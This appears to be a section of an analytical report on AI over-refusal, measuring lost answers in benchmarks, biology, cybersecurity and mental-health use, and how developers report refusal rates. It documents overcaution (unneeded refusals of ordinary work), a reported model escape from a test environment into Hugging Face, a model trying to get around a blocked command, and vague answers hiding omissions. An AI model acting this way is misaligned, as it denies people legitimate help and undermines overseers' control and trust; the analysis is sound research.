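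### Benchmark scores with refusals counted

Independent tests of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 give the clearest measurement of answers lost to refusals. Vals AI met so many refusals, especially on biology and cybersecurity, that it had Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). *Claude's Benchmark Problems* lists the resulting scores alongside a second set that counts every refusal as a failure.

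| Test | With fallback answers | Refusals counted as failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 points |
| Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 points |

The change in scoring moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond. The benchmark's questions are exam questions, so refusing them can hardly have prevented any harm.

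The fallback score measures what users get from the two models together. The other score measures Fable 5 alone, which is what programmers get if they haven't set up a fallback. Neither measures how well Fable 5 would have done without its classifiers. But no model can score above 100 per cent, so users with the fallback lost at most 6.8 points of accuracy on GPQA Diamond. Users without it lost about 38 points, assuming Fable 5 would have done as well as Opus 4.8 on the questions it refused.

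The Vals Index barely moved because it covers a broad range of work, most of which doesn't trigger the classifiers. It hides losses concentrated in a few fields, as did the average fallback rate at launch.

The same thing happened with the next version. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), counting each task that used a fallback as a failure lowered the Vals Index from 67.87 to 66.85 per cent. But on SRE Bench, a test of site reliability engineering (keeping online services running), the same change lowered the score from 22.90 to 10.69 per cent, because 195 of the 262 tasks used a fallback.

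These figures imply that Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42 per cent), but only 32 of the 195 tasks with a fallback (16 per cent). The second group of tasks may have been harder, so the use of weaker models may not explain the whole gap.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, gives a better idea of how much users lose when a weaker model takes over. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled alone, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8 per cent of the same tasks. On the tasks that the classifiers switched to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6 per cent. Those tasks don't seem to have been harder, because Opus 4.8, sometimes building on work by Fable 5, passed slightly more of them. If Fable 5 would have kept its seven-point lead on them, the switch lowered the pass rate by about seven points.

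### Who gets refused most

Biologists and other scientists lose more from unnecessary refusals than most users. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on about 8 per cent of its tasks, mostly science questions, while Anthropic reported them in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Both figures can be right, since tests contain more advanced science than ordinary conversations do.

LatchBio, which makes software for biologists and so has an interest in the subject, ran Fable 5.1 on its own tests 10,552 times. On one set of drug-development tasks, the model answered only 7 out of 100. It refused almost everything about how pathogens evade immunity or resist drugs, but also some work with less obvious risks, such as judging how a patient's genes affect their response to a medicine. It never refused tasks about zebrafish or mice and seldom refused to write data-processing scripts. A medical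 geneticist may therefore lose far more from these refusals than a colleague who studies mice.

Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started work. Typically, it had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens, so the user had paid for an analysis that stopped before it was useful. The refusal rate also depended on the software that ran the agent. On one test, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3 per cent of the time in a program called Pi but 16.8 per cent in Claude Code.

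The evidence on computer security is mixed. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), the security specialist Matt Suiche complained that asking Fable 5 for secure code was enough to trigger a switch to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Endor Labs, a security company, saw no refusals in 200 security-related coding tasks. Its test was systematic, whereas Suiche was describing personal experience, but it could have missed switches to Opus 4.8 if it looked only for refusals.

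There is much less evidence about how refusals differ between demographic groups. Confidence thresholds can make a system abstain more often in some languages than in others, but this doesn't show who gets refused for safety reasons. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a user who sought spiritual guidance from ChatGPT and blamed refusals on "Western normative frameworks". One person's interpretation can't establish that people with similar beliefs get refused more often.

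### How people react to being refused

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States play chatbot users. Each person saw eight neutral questions, such as how to make fire without matches, with a harmless or malicious motive for asking. They then rated prewritten replies on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how each kind of reply changed the ratings compared with a full answer, which scored about 5.5 for satisfaction.

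| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Willingness to use the chatbot again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.98 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.08 | −2.68 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with related information | −2.79 | −2.74 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Partial answer | −1.42 | −1.41 | −1.21 | +1.11 |

In one experiment, partial answers reduced satisfaction less than half as much as bare refusals did. But the partial answers were deliberately vague and did not tell users that anything was missing. Users rated them as slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason, presumably because they didn't notice the omission.

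Replies that openly declined and then offered related information did much worse than partial answers, so some of the advantage of partial answers may have come from concealing that anything was withheld. Anthropic's guidance for Claude rules out watering down an answer without saying so.

A bare refusal lowered satisfaction more for people with harmless motives (3.94 points) than for people with malicious motives (2.95 points). Zheng and colleagues conclude the opposite, but their statistical model treats the refusal, the motive and whether the refusal was appropriate as separate factors. The first two determine the third, so the model can't separate their effects. The figures above avoid this problem because they come from adding up the effects for each combination of motive and reply.

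The participants were playing a role and had nothing at stake, so their ratings may not reflect how people react when they need the answer.

#### When a system says it can't answer

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied abstentions rather than safety refusals. The 599 participants, all in the United States, each saw 18 questions with a mixture of right and wrong answers. Depending on the participant's group, the AI abstained on zero, two or four of the questions, with or without giving a reason.

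Participants who saw the system abstain twice rated their satisfaction with the abstentions at 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5 when it gave no reason, and at 1.91 when it gave one, such as conflicting information. With four abstentions, the ratings were 1.24 without a reason and 1.41 with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Giving a reason seems to help when the system abstains occasionally, but people lose patience when it abstains often.

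Participants were about 1.6 points more satisfied with wrong answers than with abstentions, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how much declining harms users. Training a model purely to satisfy users would teach it to guess, leaving them happier but misinformed.

Abstaining also didn't make participants trust the system more. They rated its other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never abstained. Participants with a strong need for definite answers gave systems that abstained lower overall ratings.

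#### Refusals in conversations about mental health

Experiments with single questions can't show how a refusal affects someone who has confided in a chatbot for months. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the 32 users had been refused while seeking support.

One man told a chatbot that a single drink made him more tired now than when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He no longer felt it was on his side, and he worried about what would happen to the information he had shared. Another user felt ashamed when a chatbot called a subject inappropriate. She preferred open refusals to gentle changes of subject, which she called "camouflage". The ratings in *Let Them Down Easy!* would suggest the opposite preference.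 She may have differed because she had used chatbots long enough to recognise the evasions.

The wording of an unnecessary refusal can make it worse. Li and colleagues collected 3,200 replies to harmful requests from 16 models and found that most of the models usually justified refusals on ethical grounds. That justification may suit a harmful request, but when the request is harmless, it implies that an innocent person wants to do something wrong.

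One user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right. The professionals generally supported referring people in crisis to human care, because they thought a bad reply was riskier than a refusal. One acknowledged that giving someone only a crisis number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them".

In the survey, users and professionals rated example refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' averaged 4.07, both close to neutral. Most of the examples came from online complaints, so they probably made refusals look worse than they usually are. The study shows how a refusal can hurt someone, but its sample is too small to show how often that happens.

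### Moving the work to another model

Some people who are refused switch to another AI system. One of the users Tang and colleagues interviewed switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. Others move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the original provider can't control what those models answer.

bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes such a comparison by the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick. They asked how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, helps remove human DNA from patient samples so that laboratories can find microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Claude Opus 5 answered and scored 75 per cent, but the best answers from two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85 per cent. DeepSeek's took less than four minutes and cost 5 cents.

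This is an anecdote about a single question, and Quick both wrote it and marked the answers. For these two researchers, $B'$ was at least as high as $B$, and $s$ was small because they already knew how to use the other models. A scientist who has never set up another model would lose more time, and an employer may not allow its use.

#### Accounts from security researchers

Security researchers have similar complaints, though many of them work for companies that would benefit from fewer restrictions. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reprints the opening of a TechCrunch report, which describes how restrictions meant to stop malicious hackers also hinder legitimate defenders.

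InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a news summary in Ukrainian, cites Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security company NCC Group, who explains that researchers often have to reproduce a flaw with a controlled attack to find out whether it is dangerous. Some researchers complain that even verified users may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. They then spend time rewording their requests, though the article doesn't estimate how much.

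Chris Thompson, who heads the security company RemoteThreat, argues that the big providers' restrictions push law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open-weight models such as GLM. Refusals aren't the only reason to use other models, though. At Crowdfense, which trades in software vulnerabilities, technical director Paolo Stagno's team runs models on its own computers to find and exploit flaws. It does so partly for secrecy, since an unpublished flaw can be worth millions of dollars, so fewer refusals wouldn't necessarily bring that work back to the big providers.

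*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes the most serious case. Bianco works for Cisco Talos, which sells security services. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of two models without their usual safety filters, according to Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*.

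When Hugging Face asked its main commercial model to help investigate, the model refused. Switching to the open-weight GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response. Bianco doesn't say how long the delay lasted or name any damage it caused, so we can't tell how much harm a faster response would have prevented. But Hugging Face's business involves working with open-weight models, so most companies would probably have needed longer to switch.

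### Do these moves cancel the safety gain?

Bianco argues that attackers can pick a model that won't refuse them, so the restrictions mainly slow down defenders. Scale Labs makes a similar argument.

As with a fallback, refusing an attacker prevents only $\Delta H$, which here is the extra harm the leading model makes possible compared with the best substitute the attacker can find. If 20 attacks would succeed with the leading model and 12 with an open-weight one, refusing prevents 8 attacks. If the open-weight model is just as good, refusing prevents only the attacks that attackers abandon because switching is too much trouble.

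The main reply to Bianco is that a refusal can still make attacks harder, because the attacker's substitute may be weaker, slower or more expensive. For instance, an attacker may need to remove a model's refusal training. CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that this can make the model worse at other things.

Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) gives a reason why even small obstacles to misuse can matter. Doctors know how to poison people and engineers know how to destroy bridges, but few of them do, partly because their long training also teaches professional ethics. An AI system can give dangerous abilities to people without that training. If one model refuses, a well-funded group will find another, but an amateur acting on impulse might give up.

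That argument has limits, because using an open-weight model can be easy. Constantinides and Quick used unmodified ones through an ordinary online service, and their whole comparison cost $4.59. Their question was harmless, but open-weight models may also answer dangerous ones, as DeepSeek-V3.1 did in the BioTIER tests.

Open-weight models have also become more capable. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Kimi K3 ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in July 2026. As the substitutes improve, $\Delta H$ shrinks, and so does $B-B'$ for legitimate users who can switch, though both sides still incur $s$.

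Refusals therefore improve safety less when users move to other models, but the gain doesn't necessarily disappear. It is smallest where a free model gives the same answer, as with the saponin question, and largest where the leading model is far ahead. The provider also can't see the requests these users make elsewhere, so it has less chance of detecting misuse.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI weigh unhelpfulness

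Both companies acknowledge in writing that declining to answer has downsides. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution treats excessive caution as just as real a risk as doing harm. It warns Claude against refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms, assuming bad intentions on little evidence, adding needless caveats and lecturing people.

It also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the best way to respond to all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Claude can answer others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the senders could do little damage with the answer. This exercise weighs base rates and consequences as the formulas above do, but without numbers.

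OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists maximising helpfulness and freedom for users among its general principles, alongside minimising harm. It tells models to assume good intentions and to avoid preaching when they decline.

Neither document quantifies the harm of an unnecessary refusal, so a developer can follow either one and still set a very strict threshold. Both also mainly guide the model's own behaviour, but separate classifiers caused most of the losses in the Fable 5 tests. A classifier may therefore block an answer to a biology question that Claude would otherwise have answered in full.

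## Reporting helpfulness costs beside safety gains

Developers publish some figures on unnecessary refusals, mostly in the system cards that accompany new models. How useful the figures are depends on easily overlooked details, such as which prompts the developer chose and whether the safety classifiers were running.

### OpenAI's paired graders

OpenAI defines two measures on its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page that collects its safety results. For not_unsafe, an automatic grader checks that the model produced nothing unsafe in reply to harmful requests. For not_overrefuse, the grader checks that the model complied with harmless requests.

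OpenAI still reports both safety and helpfulness, but gives safety more prominence. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI used not_unsafe as its main measure of disallowed content. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main measure is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which neither the model's reply nor its actions broke the company's policies. A model could score 100 per cent on this by refusing every request. The card also has a chart that plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. OpenAI describes Astra's position on the chart as a Pareto improvement over earlier models, meaning it did better on at least one measure and no worse on the other.

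The original pair survives in the card's biology results. The table converts them to error rates, so lower is better.

| Biology requests | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk: unsafe replies | 4.2% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Dual-use: unsafe replies | 7.4% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Benign: refused | 8.3% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

OpenAI calls the increase in refusals of benign requests since Sol a slight regression. The rate rose by only 1.1 percentage points, but that doubled it. The Pareto improvement in the general chart did not extend to biology, so a biologist who looked only at that chart would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

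The biology prompts came from synthetic data, staged attacks and real use. The table has no sample sizes or error margins and covers only the model's own replies, not the monitors that can block them. SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on, using the BioTIER prompts. Refusals of hazardous prompts rose from 66.2 per cent for Sol to 82.9 per cent for Astra, and refusals of benign prompts rose from 1 to 4.7 per cent. The increase in benign refusals is more than three times the increase in OpenAI's own test. The safeguards may not explain all the difference, because many of BioTIER's benign prompts are close to a dangerous subject.

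The card's cybersecurity results show how much one group of users loses. On tasks that call for a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates an attack, Astra completed 2.4 per cent with ordinary access and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for verified defenders. On tasks that simulate an attack on one's own systems, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 per cent. Astra has the skill, so the restrictions account for most of the gap. Because OpenAI intends these restrictions, a count of false positives could leave out this loss entirely.

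GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, resisted jailbreaks much better than its predecessors, but OpenAI warns that this may partly reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too. The warning is useful but hard to reconcile with a statement in the same appendix that the GPT-6 models are less likely to refuse harmless requests.

For accounts that look risky, OpenAI can switch Astra to a stricter boundary in biology, where its safe completion score is 0.977. That score doesn't measure how often the stricter setting would turn away a researcher whose account OpenAI had flagged by mistake. The same question arises for the next model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well. To judge such a change, readers need to know how often the models refused benign requests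 before and after it.

### Anthropic and xAI

In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports very low rates of unnecessary refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 per cent of the biology and cybersecurity questions Vals AI gave it. Both results can be right, because they cover different subjects. A user who read "very low rates of over-refusal" without the list of subjects would not have expected Fable 5 to refuse so many questions on biology and cybersecurity.

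For the next version, Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5.1, the model most people use. This is a reasonable way to study what the model itself has learned. But classifiers can also affect the responses Fable users get, so the Mythos results don't measure the refusal rate those users will see.

The summary of results for Claude Sonnet 5 is more balanced. Anthropic reports in a single sentence that, in tests of cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, the model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses harmless ones more often.

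xAI, the developer of Grok, trains the model to refuse harmful requests and also uses filters that reject some requests before they reach it. When LatchBio tested Grok 4.6 from outside, it found no erroneous refusals on its other biology benchmarks, and concluded that Grok's refusals came mainly from the model and not from separate moderation. This is encouraging, but how much a result of zero proves depends on the number of tasks.

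### Choices that change a figure

Suppose 1,000 people each have ten sessions with a chatbot and make ten requests per session. The system wrongly refuses 100 of the 100,000 requests. The table shows three ways those refusals could be distributed.

| Where the 100 refusals fall | Requests affected | Sessions affected | Users affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each for 100 users | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
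| One in every session of 10 users | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| All in one session each of 10 users | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |

A developer could truthfully report either 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent for the first case. In the second case, the system fails ten people every time they use it, but none of the three percentages shows this, so a report would also need to show how refusals vary between users.

Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5 per cent of sessions. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* comments that the false positive rate could be greater or less than 5 per cent. It can't be greater as a share of all sessions, because false positives are only some of the cases in which the safeguards trigger, but it could be close to 100 per cent as a share of harmless biology questions.

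The denominator matters just as much for missed harm. OpenAI forecast that 0.07 per cent of all GPT-5.6 Sol replies would contain disallowed sexual content. If 1 in 100 user requests were for such content, and the model never produced it unasked, it would be complying with 7 per cent of those requests. If only 1 in 1,000 were, it would be complying with 70 per cent.

#### Fallbacks and excluded answers

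Testers of Fable 5 counted fallbacks differently, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis included the fallback model's answers in its scores, Vals AI published scores with and without them, and Agents' Last Exam separated the tasks that Fable had handled alone. The classifiers intervened in about 35 per cent of that exam's tasks. Its pass rate was 22.8 per cent on tasks without a fallback and 17.6 per cent on tasks with one, and we can use these figures to calculate the score each counting method would give.

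| Treatment of fallbacks | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 22.8% |
| Count the fallback model's answers | 21.0% |
| Count them as failures | 14.8% |

The first figure is the best guide to Fable's own ability, and the other two show what users get with and without a fallback.

Capability scores can hide refusals in the same way. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model a score of about 61 per cent on a difficult virology test, but excludes refused questions. SecureBio explains that such scores do not measure how much help users can get with the safeguards on. If the safeguards blocked 40 per cent of the questions and the model answered 61 per cent of the rest correctly, a user would get correct answers to only about 37 per cent of all the questions.

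#### Test prompts and live traffic

Developers often choose test prompts because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI chose the prompts for its main safety tests this way, and warns that the error rates are not representative of average use. Such tests are useful for comparing two models, but they are a poor way to predict how many users a service will refuse.

Live traffic is better for that prediction, especially for unnecessary refusals, because reviewers can take a few hundred blocked requests and count how many were harmless. Missed harm is much harder to find by sampling. If a service answers 20 harmful requests in every million, a random sample of 10,000 requests will probably contain none. A developer may therefore do best to estimate unnecessary refusals from live traffic and missed harm from test prompts.

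As a compromise, a developer could forecast unnecessary refusals with simulations like the one OpenAI ran for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a check with GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. The sample excluded conversations with images or audio, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People with confidential work may be more likely to opt out, so the sample could miss some of the professionals whom refusals affect most.

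#### Settings and dates

How much a model reasons before it replies can also affect the result. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting, which most users get, and capability tests at the highest. Both choices make sense, but the safety and capability scores then describe the model at different settings.

A refusal rate can also go out of date before the model is released. SecureBio received an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and asked it for help evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. With the biology classifiers off, the model refused 2.1 per cent of the requests. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. With production safeguards on, every version refused every request. Accurate reports written within a few weeks of each other could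 therefore have given either 2.1 or 100 per cent, depending on the version and whether the classifiers were on.

A model's results can change after release because providers keep adjusting their safeguards, as Anthropic did in November, when Claude Opus 5.5 began to answer many more of BioTIER's benign prompts. Results can also change because the test does. OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 5 per cent of runs, then gave 7.3 per cent in an appendix after updating the test. A comparison is therefore most reliable when the developer runs both models on the same version of the test at about the same time.

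### How much a sample can show

Suppose that a model refuses none of 300 harmless prompts. Its true refusal rate could still be about 1 per cent, because a model with that rate would get through all 300 without a refusal about one time in twenty:

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05.$$

If a test of $n$ prompts finds no refusals, the true refusal rate could plausibly be as high as $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. A test of 60 prompts can therefore rule out only rates above about 5 per cent, and a developer who wants to show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent needs about 3,000 prompts. The 60-prompt test could miss a rate of 1 per cent, which would mean 10,000 refusals in a million harmless requests.

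Repeating the same prompts helps less than adding new ones. A tester might give a model 100 prompts five times each and get no refusals. If the model treats a given prompt the same way every time, the 500 replies provide only 100 separate pieces of evidence, and the rule of three puts the upper limit on the refusal rate at 3 per cent. The limit would be 0.6 per cent if all 500 replies were independent.

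The same problem affects rates above zero. Astra's refusal rate of 4.7 per cent on BioTIER's 144 benign prompts amounts to about seven refusals. If we treat the prompts as a random sample of similar questions, the true rate could be from about 2 to 10 per cent.

OpenAI gives error margins for some of its jailbreak tests. In one, Astra withstood 91.5 per cent of the cybersecurity attacks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 88.4 to 94.4. The refusal rate for benign biology prompts needs error margins too. To tell whether a rise from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent was due to chance, OpenAI would need roughly 1,000 benign prompts for each model, or somewhat fewer if it compared the two models prompt by prompt.

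Margins of error account only for random variation in which prompts are sampled, so even a huge sample of prompts about school biology would reveal little about how a model responds to virologists.

### A report on an invented safeguard

Suppose a developer adds a safeguard to a chatbot. In tests, the share of harmful requests that the chatbot answers falls from 8 to 2 per cent, and the share of benign requests that it refuses rises from 1 to 4 per cent. The developer could correctly say that the safeguard cut harmful answers by 75 per cent, and a critic could correctly say that it quadrupled unnecessary refusals, but neither figure shows whether the change was worthwhile.

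To find out, we need the base rate. If 1,000 of every million requests are harmful, the results are as follows.

| Per million requests | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 80 | 20 | −60 |
| Benign requests refused | 9,990 | 39,960 | +29,970 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 8.4% | 2.4% | −6.0 points |

The safeguard prevents 60 harmful answers and causes 29,970 more unnecessary refusals, or about 500 for each harmful answer avoided. Youden's J, meanwhile, improves from 0.91 to 0.94. In general, if $\pi$ is the base rate, $\Delta F$ the rise in the benign refusal rate and $\Delta M$ the fall in the share of harmful requests answered, the number of extra refusals per harmful answer avoided is

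$$N=\frac{(1-\pi)\,\Delta F}{\pi\,\Delta M}=\frac{0.999\times 0.03}{0.001\times 0.06}\approx 500.$$

#### How certain the figure is

If the developer tested 500 harmful and 2,000 benign prompts, sampling error alone would leave a range of about 300 to 950 refusals per harmful answer avoided. The base rate matters more and is often even less certain.

| Harmful requests per million | Harmful answers avoided | Extra refusals | Refusals per harmful answer avoided |
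|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 29,997 | about 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 29,970 | about 500 |
| 10,000 | 600 | 29,700 | about 50 |

A developer who doesn't know the base rate can publish a table like this one and let readers see how much depends on it.

The choice of test prompts can matter as much. Suppose all the benign test prompts were borderline, but only 5 per cent of real benign requests are, and the safeguard adds no refusals among the rest. The safeguard would then cause about 1,500 extra refusals, or 25 for each harmful answer avoided, instead of 29,970.

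The same calculation works with published figures. In OpenAI's biology tests, the move from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra reduced unsafe replies to severe-risk requests by 5.5 percentage points and raised benign refusals by 1.1. If 1 in 1,000 requests posed a severe risk (the base rate), there would be about 200 additional benign refusals for each unsafe reply avoided. SecureBio's results give about 220, although the error rates in its tests were much higher. The two figures may be close by coincidence, and neither predicts what happens in real use, because the base rate is invented and many of the prompts are unusually difficult.

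#### When the trade is worthwhile

Whether 500 unnecessary refusals are too many to prevent one harmful answer depends on how much harm that answer would have done. If each refusal wastes five minutes of a user's time, the 500 refusals waste about 42 hours in total. That is too much time to waste to prevent a rude poem about a colleague.

Preventing answers that give instructions for a biological weapon can do far more good than harm. Suppose that one such answer in 100,000 would lead to an attack that kills 1,000 people, each of whom would have lived another 40 years. Preventing one answer would then save about 3,500 hours of life on average, more than 80 times what is lost by preventing it. But if 99 out of 100 attackers would get the same help from another model, preventing an answer would save only 35 hours on average, and the safeguard would do slightly more harm than good.

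The loss to users can vary as much as the harm. If 1 in 100 refused users loses an eight-hour working day instead of five minutes, the user time lost per harmful answer prevented nearly doubles, to 81 hours.

An average over all harmful requests can also hide which ones the safeguard stops. If 990 of the 1,000 harmful requests are for insults and 10 are for weapons, the safeguard could achieve the whole reduction by blocking insults, without blocking any more requests about weapons. OpenAI's biology table avoids part of this problem by separating severe-risk from dual-use requests.

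### The case against publishing

Some of these figures could help attackers. If a developer revealed that its classifier missed 1 per cent of requests about one toxin and 30 per cent about another, attackers would know which toxin to ask about first. OpenAI's public summary omits information that attackers could use, and the company has shared its detailed biological threat scenarios only with selected outsiders.

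This is a good reason to withhold detailed miss rates, but a much weaker one for withholding benign refusal rates. Legitimate users already see those refusals, and knowing how many there are doesn't show anyone how to get a dangerous answer. Developers can publish miss rates for broad areas and give the details to independent testers. They can also delay publication until they have fixed a weakness. SecureBio published the 2.1 per cent refusal rate on 2 December, after OpenAI had corrected the problem and released the model.

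Developers might also try to lower a model's benign refusal rate without making it more helpful. A company could train the model on the test prompts, or have it replace open refusals with vague answers that a grader accepts. But publishing only safety scores also creates a bad incentive, because a developer can raise them by making the model refuse more. Publishing both measures at least makes that strategy visible.

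Private prompts make it harder to train a model for a test. Half of the attacks in OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from an attacking model that the company had not used to produce training data. Developers could likewise set aside benign prompts, or let outsiders write them. People would still have to read a sample of replies to catch vague answers that don't give users what they asked for.

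Critics could also object that published rates invite unfair comparisons, since each company has its own prompts, graders and policies. OpenAI advises against comparing most scores across its system cards. This is a reason to use a shared outside test, such as BioTIER, alongside each company's own tests. The objection doesn't apply to reporting how one company's old and new models performed on the same prompts.

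The hardest objection to answer is that publishing a high count of unnecessary refusals could push companies to loosen safeguards that are worth keeping. Users notice and complain about these refusals, but nobody can point to an attack that a refusal prevented. Reporting results by severity reduces this risk because it lets a company defend strict settings for weapons while relaxing them for insults. Some risk remains because the chance of a catastrophe is much harder to estimate than the number of refusals.

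### What a report should contain

A report on a new model or safeguard should include:

- The rates of missed harm and unnecessary refusal, before and after the change. A model can get a perfect safe completion rate by refusing everything.
- The safeguards that were on during the test. Results for Mythos 5.1 leave out classifiers that Fable 5.1 users encounter.
- The kinds of prompts, with separate results for each subject and level of severity. Fable 5 rarely refused harmless prompts in some areas but refused nearly everything in biology.
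- The number of different prompts and the margin of error. A test of 300 prompts can miss a refusal rate of 1 per cent.
- The denominator, and how refusals vary between users. The same 100 refusals can affect 0.1 per cent of requests and 10 per cent of users.
- The treatment of fallbacks and partial answers. Fable 5's pass rate on Agents' Last Exam could be 14.8, 21.0 or 22.8 per cent.
- Results for users with and without verified access. Astra completed 92 per cent of proof-of-concept exploits for one group and 2.4 per cent for the other.
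- The model version, settings and test date. GPT-6.2 Astra's refusal rate on one test went from 2.1 to 100 per cent before release.
- The number of extra refusals per harmful answer avoided, for several base rates. In the invented example, it ranged from 50 to 5,000.
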